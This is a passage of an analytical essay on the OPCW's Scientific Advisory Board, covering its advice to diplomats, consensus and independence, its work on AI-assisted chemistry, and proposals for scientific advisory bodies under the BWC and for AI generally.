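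Forman calls the ability to follow such explanations scientific literacy. Diplomats don't need to do the chemistry themselves, but they need to know enough to question an expert and recognise a misleading claim. In a conference abstract, he wrote that useful advice also requires experts who can communicate clearly with the people receiving it. In his essay for chemistry teachers, he compared the problems of trust between scientists and policymakers to those between States Parties.

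The Board's 2016 advice on storing samples shows why scientific literacy can matter. The Board explained that chemical warfare agents break down over time, so two laboratories can report different chemicals from halves of the same sample if they tested them at different times or stored them differently. Both results can be credible if the laboratories used validated methods and suitable control samples. A delegate who didn't know this might conclude that one laboratory had made a mistake or lied, and could easily dismiss sound evidence in a dispute over an alleged attack.

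### Did the briefings change any decisions?

In 2018, Forman and his co-authors described the aims and content of the briefings, but they gave no measure of what diplomats learned or whether anyone changed position afterwards. Their favourable view also comes partly from people who ran or supported the programme. Most of the remaining evidence concerns timing.

States Parties approved the change to the inspectors' database three years after Gregg's talk on chemical analysis. The briefings may have helped delegates follow the proposal, but the attacks in Syria had given them a much stronger reason to accept it. At a November 2017 briefing on new ways of producing chemicals, diplomats made ice cream in plastic bags that stood in for disposable bioreactors. The exercise may have made biological production easier to understand, but it did not end the dispute about the phrase "produced by synthesis".

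Another possible sign of influence came in July 2018, when a working group of States Parties published its priorities for the coming years. Like the Board, it recommended considering risk-based inspections and adopting new technologies for inspectors. Forman and his co-authors took this as evidence that at least some governments were using the Board's advice. The group had started drafting before the Board's report came out, but the Board had presented its findings to the group earlier that year. It is therefore plausible that the Board influenced the group, though some members may already have held the same views.

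The evidence that recipients must want scientific advice for it to have an effect is stronger than the evidence that teaching them science changes their decisions. Scientific literacy may still improve a decision without changing which side a government takes. For example, a diplomat who understands an objection may negotiate a narrower exemption instead of rejecting a proposal.

The OPCW could collect better evidence without much difficulty by asking delegations which advice they sent home and what happened to it, or by testing whether diplomats could interpret a laboratory report before and after a briefing. In their proposals for the BWC, Forman and colleagues recommend finding out how States Parties use scientific advice and revising the advisory body's work accordingly. Doing the same at the OPCW would help show whether its briefings deserve the credit their organisers give them.

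### Consensus and dissent

The Board's advice reflects the agreement of all its members. Forman and colleagues think such independent advice is highly credible when the group giving it is as diverse as the governments it serves. A delegate can hardly attribute a conclusion to a rival government's politics if scientists from the delegate's own region also accepted it.

Members of a board can agree and still be wrong, so it helps to show their work to other scientists. The Board turned its advice on sample storage into a review article for a scientific journal. It did the same with its work on riot control agents, which was published in December 2018, about 21 months after the Director-General received the advice. Publication let outside chemists look for errors, although governments already had the findings on riot control agents by then.

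In the cases here, the longest delays came after the Board had agreed, which weakens the objection that consensus takes too long. The States Parties took seventeen years to act on the recommendation on unlisted chemicals. The Board answered the Director-General's 2017 question about riot control agents before the end of March, though it could build on its work since the 2014 request.

Requiring consensus could also weaken advice, because any member could insist on removing whatever they dislike. The Board's position on "produced by synthesis" is a counterexample, since it is broad and plainly unwelcome to some governments. But agreed recommendations are a biased sample, because disagreement may leave no recommendation to count, and readers cannot tell how much stronger an agreed text was in its first draft.

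According to the unsigned essay, when the Board cannot settle a question, it uses its reports to discuss the issues preventing a recommendation. This is better than a vague compromise because governments learn that the science is unsettled and where more research might help.

Forman and colleagues propose recording disagreement without naming the dissenters, which could also make scientists more willing to disagree with colleagues from allied states. But readers then can't check whether a dissenter has a political motive, or whether the minority includes the leading specialist. Reports can reduce this problem by setting out each side's evidence and reasoning in enough detail for other scientists to assess.

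### Keeping a distance from diplomats

Advisers who often meet diplomats may learn which recommendations are welcome. The Director-General speaks to the Board at its meetings, asks it questions and comments on its reports in writing. Forman regards this exchange as useful guidance, but a board that wants its advice accepted could start to avoid subjects that cause trouble.

The Board's members follow a code of conduct, and in May 2024 its chair described its advice as impartial and free from political influence, according to the OPCW's report of that session. This description is weak evidence of independence, because any chair would be expected to give it. The Board's persistence over "produced by synthesis" is better evidence, because dropping the subject would have been easier. It makes it unlikely that the Board just gives governments the answers they want, but it does not rule out subtler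 influence on which subjects the Board studies.

Forman and colleagues want scientific advice to be independent and to address the needs of the people receiving it. These aims are compatible if diplomats help to choose the questions and scientists alone write the answers. The Board also needs to be free to raise subjects that nobody has asked about, or governments could avoid unwelcome advice by never requesting it. The OPCW publishes the Board's answers and the Director-General's responses, so outsiders can compare them, but outsiders have no similar way to learn which subjects the members decided not to pursue.

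## Advice on AI, and whether the model suits other fields

The Board did pursue AI as a subject. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group, traces this interest to 2012, when the Board told a Review Conference about growing chemical databases and wider sharing of data.

In November 2015 Forman briefed diplomats on autonomous systems and AI in chemistry. His slides, *Developments in Science and Technology*, covered connected devices, self-driving cars and IBM's Watson, a computer system then offered for medical diagnosis. He presented these mainly as opportunities for the treaty, for example in collecting data, and advised diplomats to look for technologies from other sectors that could be used in chemistry. That was sound advice, since many of the important advances in AI have come from outside chemistry. But the slides gave nobody anything to check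 or do, and their claim that "If it can be imagined – it can probably be built!" can't be tested.

The Board discussed AI again at the Rio workshop in 2017. In its 2018 report to the Review Conference, the Board included a section on AI and related subjects and recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing them. Four years later, the Board held a workshop to do so.

### The 2022 workshop

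Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues (2023) describe the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*. The Board and IUPAC held it in The Hague in June 2022. Forman, who had left the OPCW by then, attended for IUPAC, helped lead the discussions and co-wrote the report. The report lists 30 participants, 16 of whom were Board members.

Sean Ekins of the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described a thought experiment his team had published three months earlier. Using only computers, the team found that software for discovering medicines could also propose large numbers of toxic molecules. The company already had the technical skill to do this, but it began to think about misuse only after a meeting with scientists, industry and arms control specialists. This is good evidence for Forman's view that advisers need contact with working scientists.

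Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered the danger obvious but thought people should not exaggerate it. He pointed out that a program's output is only a prediction and leaves many practical questions for a chemist to answer. Marwin Segler of Microsoft expected that within five to ten years chemists would use AI to plan syntheses, improve reactions and generate new molecules. By March 2026 the Board's working group was describing all three uses as increasingly common in research and industry. Segler's estimate was, if anything, cautious, although early versions of these tools existed when he gave it.

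Saeed and colleagues called for ethical guidelines and more training to help scientists recognise misuse, and thought tighter security around the software might be appropriate. They did not say which organisation should do any of this. In 2023 the Board recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry, including its benefits.

### Meetings and a research contest

The OPCW did much more on AI from 2024. In April the Director-General met ten AI experts, two of them Board members. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participating organisations. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat for 190 people from governments, industry, universities and other organisations, who represented 46 States Parties, fewer than a quarter of the total. According to an OPCW note (2025),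 the conference stressed that all regions should be able to share in the benefits of AI.

The OPCW also launched its AI Research Challenge, which reused the format of the plant contest. The European Union and the United Kingdom funded the challenge, which sought ways for AI to strengthen the organisation's own work, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*. The selected teams worked through 2025. One team, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, set out to build AI tools that find distinctive chemical signatures in mass spectra, which could help investigators compare samples of a warfare agent.

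Forman and colleagues cite the challenge as a recent example of Board advice that led to action. They wrote while the teams were still at work, so the action they cite was the contest itself. In March 2026 the European Union (2026) was still waiting for the final report. At least one entrant also sat on the Board and its AI working group, which recommended considering the contest's results. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but are a reason to have outsiders judge the results.

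### The working group's report

The Board recommended a working group on AI in 2024, and the Director-General announced one that July. It ran for the calendar year 2025. Its task was to find out how AI might affect the CWC, for good or ill, in six areas:

- planning chemical syntheses;
- automated and remote production;
- the care and reliability of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals;
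- combining data from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

The Director-General also asked which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use, what signs might reveal misuse, and which existing safeguards could help.

Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a Board member who works at Accenture, chaired the group. Only three of its fifteen members sat on the Board during the group's mandate. Most of the others came from universities, but Google DeepMind, the chemical software company Chemical.AI and CAS, which keeps the main registry of chemical substances, each supplied one member. The group met in person three times and online every two weeks for most of the year, and it heard 26 presentations.

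They found that AI could help inspectors but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design harmful chemicals. They were particularly concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories, which people can increasingly operate remotely. As these laboratories come to depend less on a chemist's practical experience, the usual signs of a weapons programme may change. Forman and Kelle had been somewhat reassured by how hard it is to turn a published discovery into a weapon, but this finding weakens that reassurance for the future.

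The group agreed on sixteen recommendations by consensus. It advised the OPCW to keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories, hire data scientists and software engineers, and work with States Parties on a list of signs of misuse. It also advised the OPCW to keep track of companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses and make them aware of the risks. Another recommendation was to build a system that reads States Parties' declarations and puts the data into a searchable form, with experts checking the results. For States Parties, the group proposed training and a scheme to pair countries advanced in AI with those that are not.

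In slides about the report, the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the analysis as scientific and "policy-neutral", leaving political considerations to the Director-General and States Parties. This is only partly convincing. Although the group left the decisions to others, it had to consider which safeguards and governance systems could prevent misuse, which is hard to do without some view about policy.

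The first official reaction came on 10 March 2026, when the Director-General called the report relevant and up to date in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) and invited States Parties to use it as a basis for discussion. The Board still had to adopt the report formally, and he would then decide whether to endorse it. The European Union welcomed the report at the same Council meeting and called for continuous expert monitoring of AI.

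### Did early notice lead to early action?

Forman's briefing came more than ten years before the working group's report. For most of that time, noticing AI led mainly to advice to keep watching it. The Board gave that advice in 2018 and 2023, and the working group made it the first of its recommendations in 2026.

Some of the delay was sensible. In 2015 it was unclear which AI tools would matter to chemists, and an expensive system bought then would probably have been obsolete by 2020. Repeating the advice to monitor is also reasonable when the technology keeps changing.

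The OPCW could still have made modest preparations that did not depend on any forecast. The working group wants it to convert all declarations into machine-readable form, which would have been useful to the Secretariat in 2015 however AI developed. The OPCW could also have added staff with expertise in emerging technologies, which the Board requested in 2024 and 2025 and the working group had to request again in 2026.

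When the Board did make a specific proposal that the Director-General could carry out himself, he acted quickly, and the working group started within a year of the recommendation. AI was receiving attention everywhere by then, so the Board's early interest may have contributed little to the quick start. Because of its earlier work, however, several members already knew the subject.

In 2025 the OPCW also introduced an AI-supported platform for horizon scanning, which analyses scientific publications, patents and news. This should help with the volume of literature that worried Forman and his co-authors in 2018, but it does not solve the other problem they raised, that people who build a technology know things they have not published.

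### A scientific body for the BWC

Biology is the most natural field in which to try the Board's model again, and the chemical and biological weapons treaties already overlap. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The Director-General replied that such a use would fall under the CWC and might also fall under the BWC. The OPCW has staff and laboratories to help with such a case, but the BWC has no equivalent.

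In the BWC proposal that Forman and colleagues discuss, each State Party could nominate one scientist to the large review group, and up to 25 of them would form the reporting committee. Temporary working groups could bring in other specialists. States Parties would fund the body through their regular contributions, supplemented by voluntary donations, and each Review Conference would decide whether to renew its mandate.

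This design lets every country take part, which is impossible on the OPCW's 25-member Board. But it could produce far more material than diplomats can use. Forman and colleagues therefore suggest that the review group send its detailed findings to the committee and only a short procedural report to States Parties.

They also advise against fixing the body's topics once a year or once every five years, because the science may change in between. States Parties should be able to ask new questions, and the scientists should be able to raise subjects themselves. The chair and vice-chairs, who should be scientists, could comment on a request before work starts, so that the body does not receive a political dispute presented as a technical question. Governments should explain why they want the advice and how they mean to use it.

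The BWC has no Director-General to respond to reports in writing, so Forman and colleagues suggest that a respected official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs do so.

Such an official could explain the advice but do little to carry it out, which is a more serious obstacle than Forman and colleagues' proposal suggests. The Board's advice has often worked best when OPCW staff or designated laboratories could use it without waiting for a vote. A BWC body would have to rely almost entirely on governments, which have been the slowest to use the Board's advice. The body could still help countries with few scientists and prepare the ground for later decisions, but it probably wouldn't match the Board's practical results unless States Parties also gave the BWC more staff.

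### Where the negotiations stand

The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group of States Parties to negotiate measures in seven areas, including science and technology, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Forman and colleagues described the draft decision on the scientific body as "very mature" in 2025, but States Parties had not agreed to it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegations made some progress in August 2026 on when the scientific body would report, on annual reports to States Parties and on periodic compilations for Review Conferences. They remained far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials and technology, and had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for the next Review Conference, in 2027. If they insist on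 agreeing on all seven areas together, the dispute over transfers could delay the scientific body, even though that dispute has little to do with science advice.

On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the negotiators that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

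The history of the CWC suggests that vague wording can make agreement easier. Jean Pascal Zanders, the disarmament researcher who writes The Trench, argues that such wording, which he calls constructive ambiguity, helped the CWC's negotiators agree on a scientific board. The treaty requires a board of independent experts but leaves its terms of reference to the States Parties, who could settle them once the treaty was in force. They revised the terms in 2004.

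The BWC's negotiators are trying to settle much more in advance, including the rules of procedure. Leaving some of this for later might save time, but it would be riskier than it was for the CWC, whose board has a permanent place in the treaty and an organisation to support it. An unhappy government would find it easier to obstruct a BWC body with vague rules and a mandate that needs regular renewal.

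### A trial in Trieste

Scientists have already tried out a body of this kind. On 27 and 28 February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy. The experts acted as a scientific advisory body for the BWC and considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation. One participant played the science advisor.

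The experts held a general discussion and then divided into two smaller groups. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), they stressed the need to keep reviewing developments in AI that affect biology, and they informally endorsed a report of the exercise but did not try to write recommendations.

The trial is good evidence that a varied group of scientists can discuss a difficult subject and quickly endorse an account of it. It is much weaker evidence that a BWC body would work, because disagreements are most likely to become political over recommendations. The experts also did not have to persuade real delegations to act. In a more demanding trial, scientists nominated by governments would try to agree on two or three recommendations, and diplomats would then say what they would do with them.

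### Could the model work for AI in general?

Forman and colleagues wrote their advice on independence, diversity and contact with governments for a weapons treaty. It would probably also apply to a scientific body on AI, but the comparison below goes beyond what they set out to show.

The Board's work starts from a ban that States Parties have already accepted, so it can judge a discovery's relevance by whether it affects the ban or the means of enforcing it. No comparable treaty covers AI in general. A scientific body could describe what AI systems can do, but governments would still disagree about which abilities were unacceptable, and scientists cannot settle that disagreement for them. Even within chemistry, the CWC bans making a chemical weapon with the help of AI, but the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI itself.

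Information would also be harder to get. No treaty gives international inspectors the kind of access to AI companies that the CWC gives them to chemical plants, so an advisory body would depend on what the companies chose to share. The Board's working group had a member from Google DeepMind but none from the other leading developers of general-purpose AI models. Company scientists can tell a board a great deal about how a technology works, but they are in a difficult position if the board asks about their employer's unreleased products.

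The working group published its report twenty months after the Director-General announced the group's creation. Its members tried to keep up with the speed of change by meeting online every two weeks, and they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help combine their drafts. They still concluded that no single assessment could be enough. A board on AI might do better to publish short factual updates every few months and keep the slower process of consensus for recommendations.

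The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members, like the Board's, serve as individuals. Its main product is an annual report meant to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The Board advises an organisation that can carry out some of its recommendations, but the UN panel has no such organisation behind it. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it could not take over the Board's work on weapons.

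An annual report may still be too slow for some developments, but the UN panel's narrower task suits a field where governments have not agreed on common rules. The panel can give them a shared account of the evidence while they argue about what to do. If they later agree to ban or limit particular uses of AI, they will have more reason to copy the Board. They could then give the panel's successor a permanent place in the treaty, as the Board had from the start.
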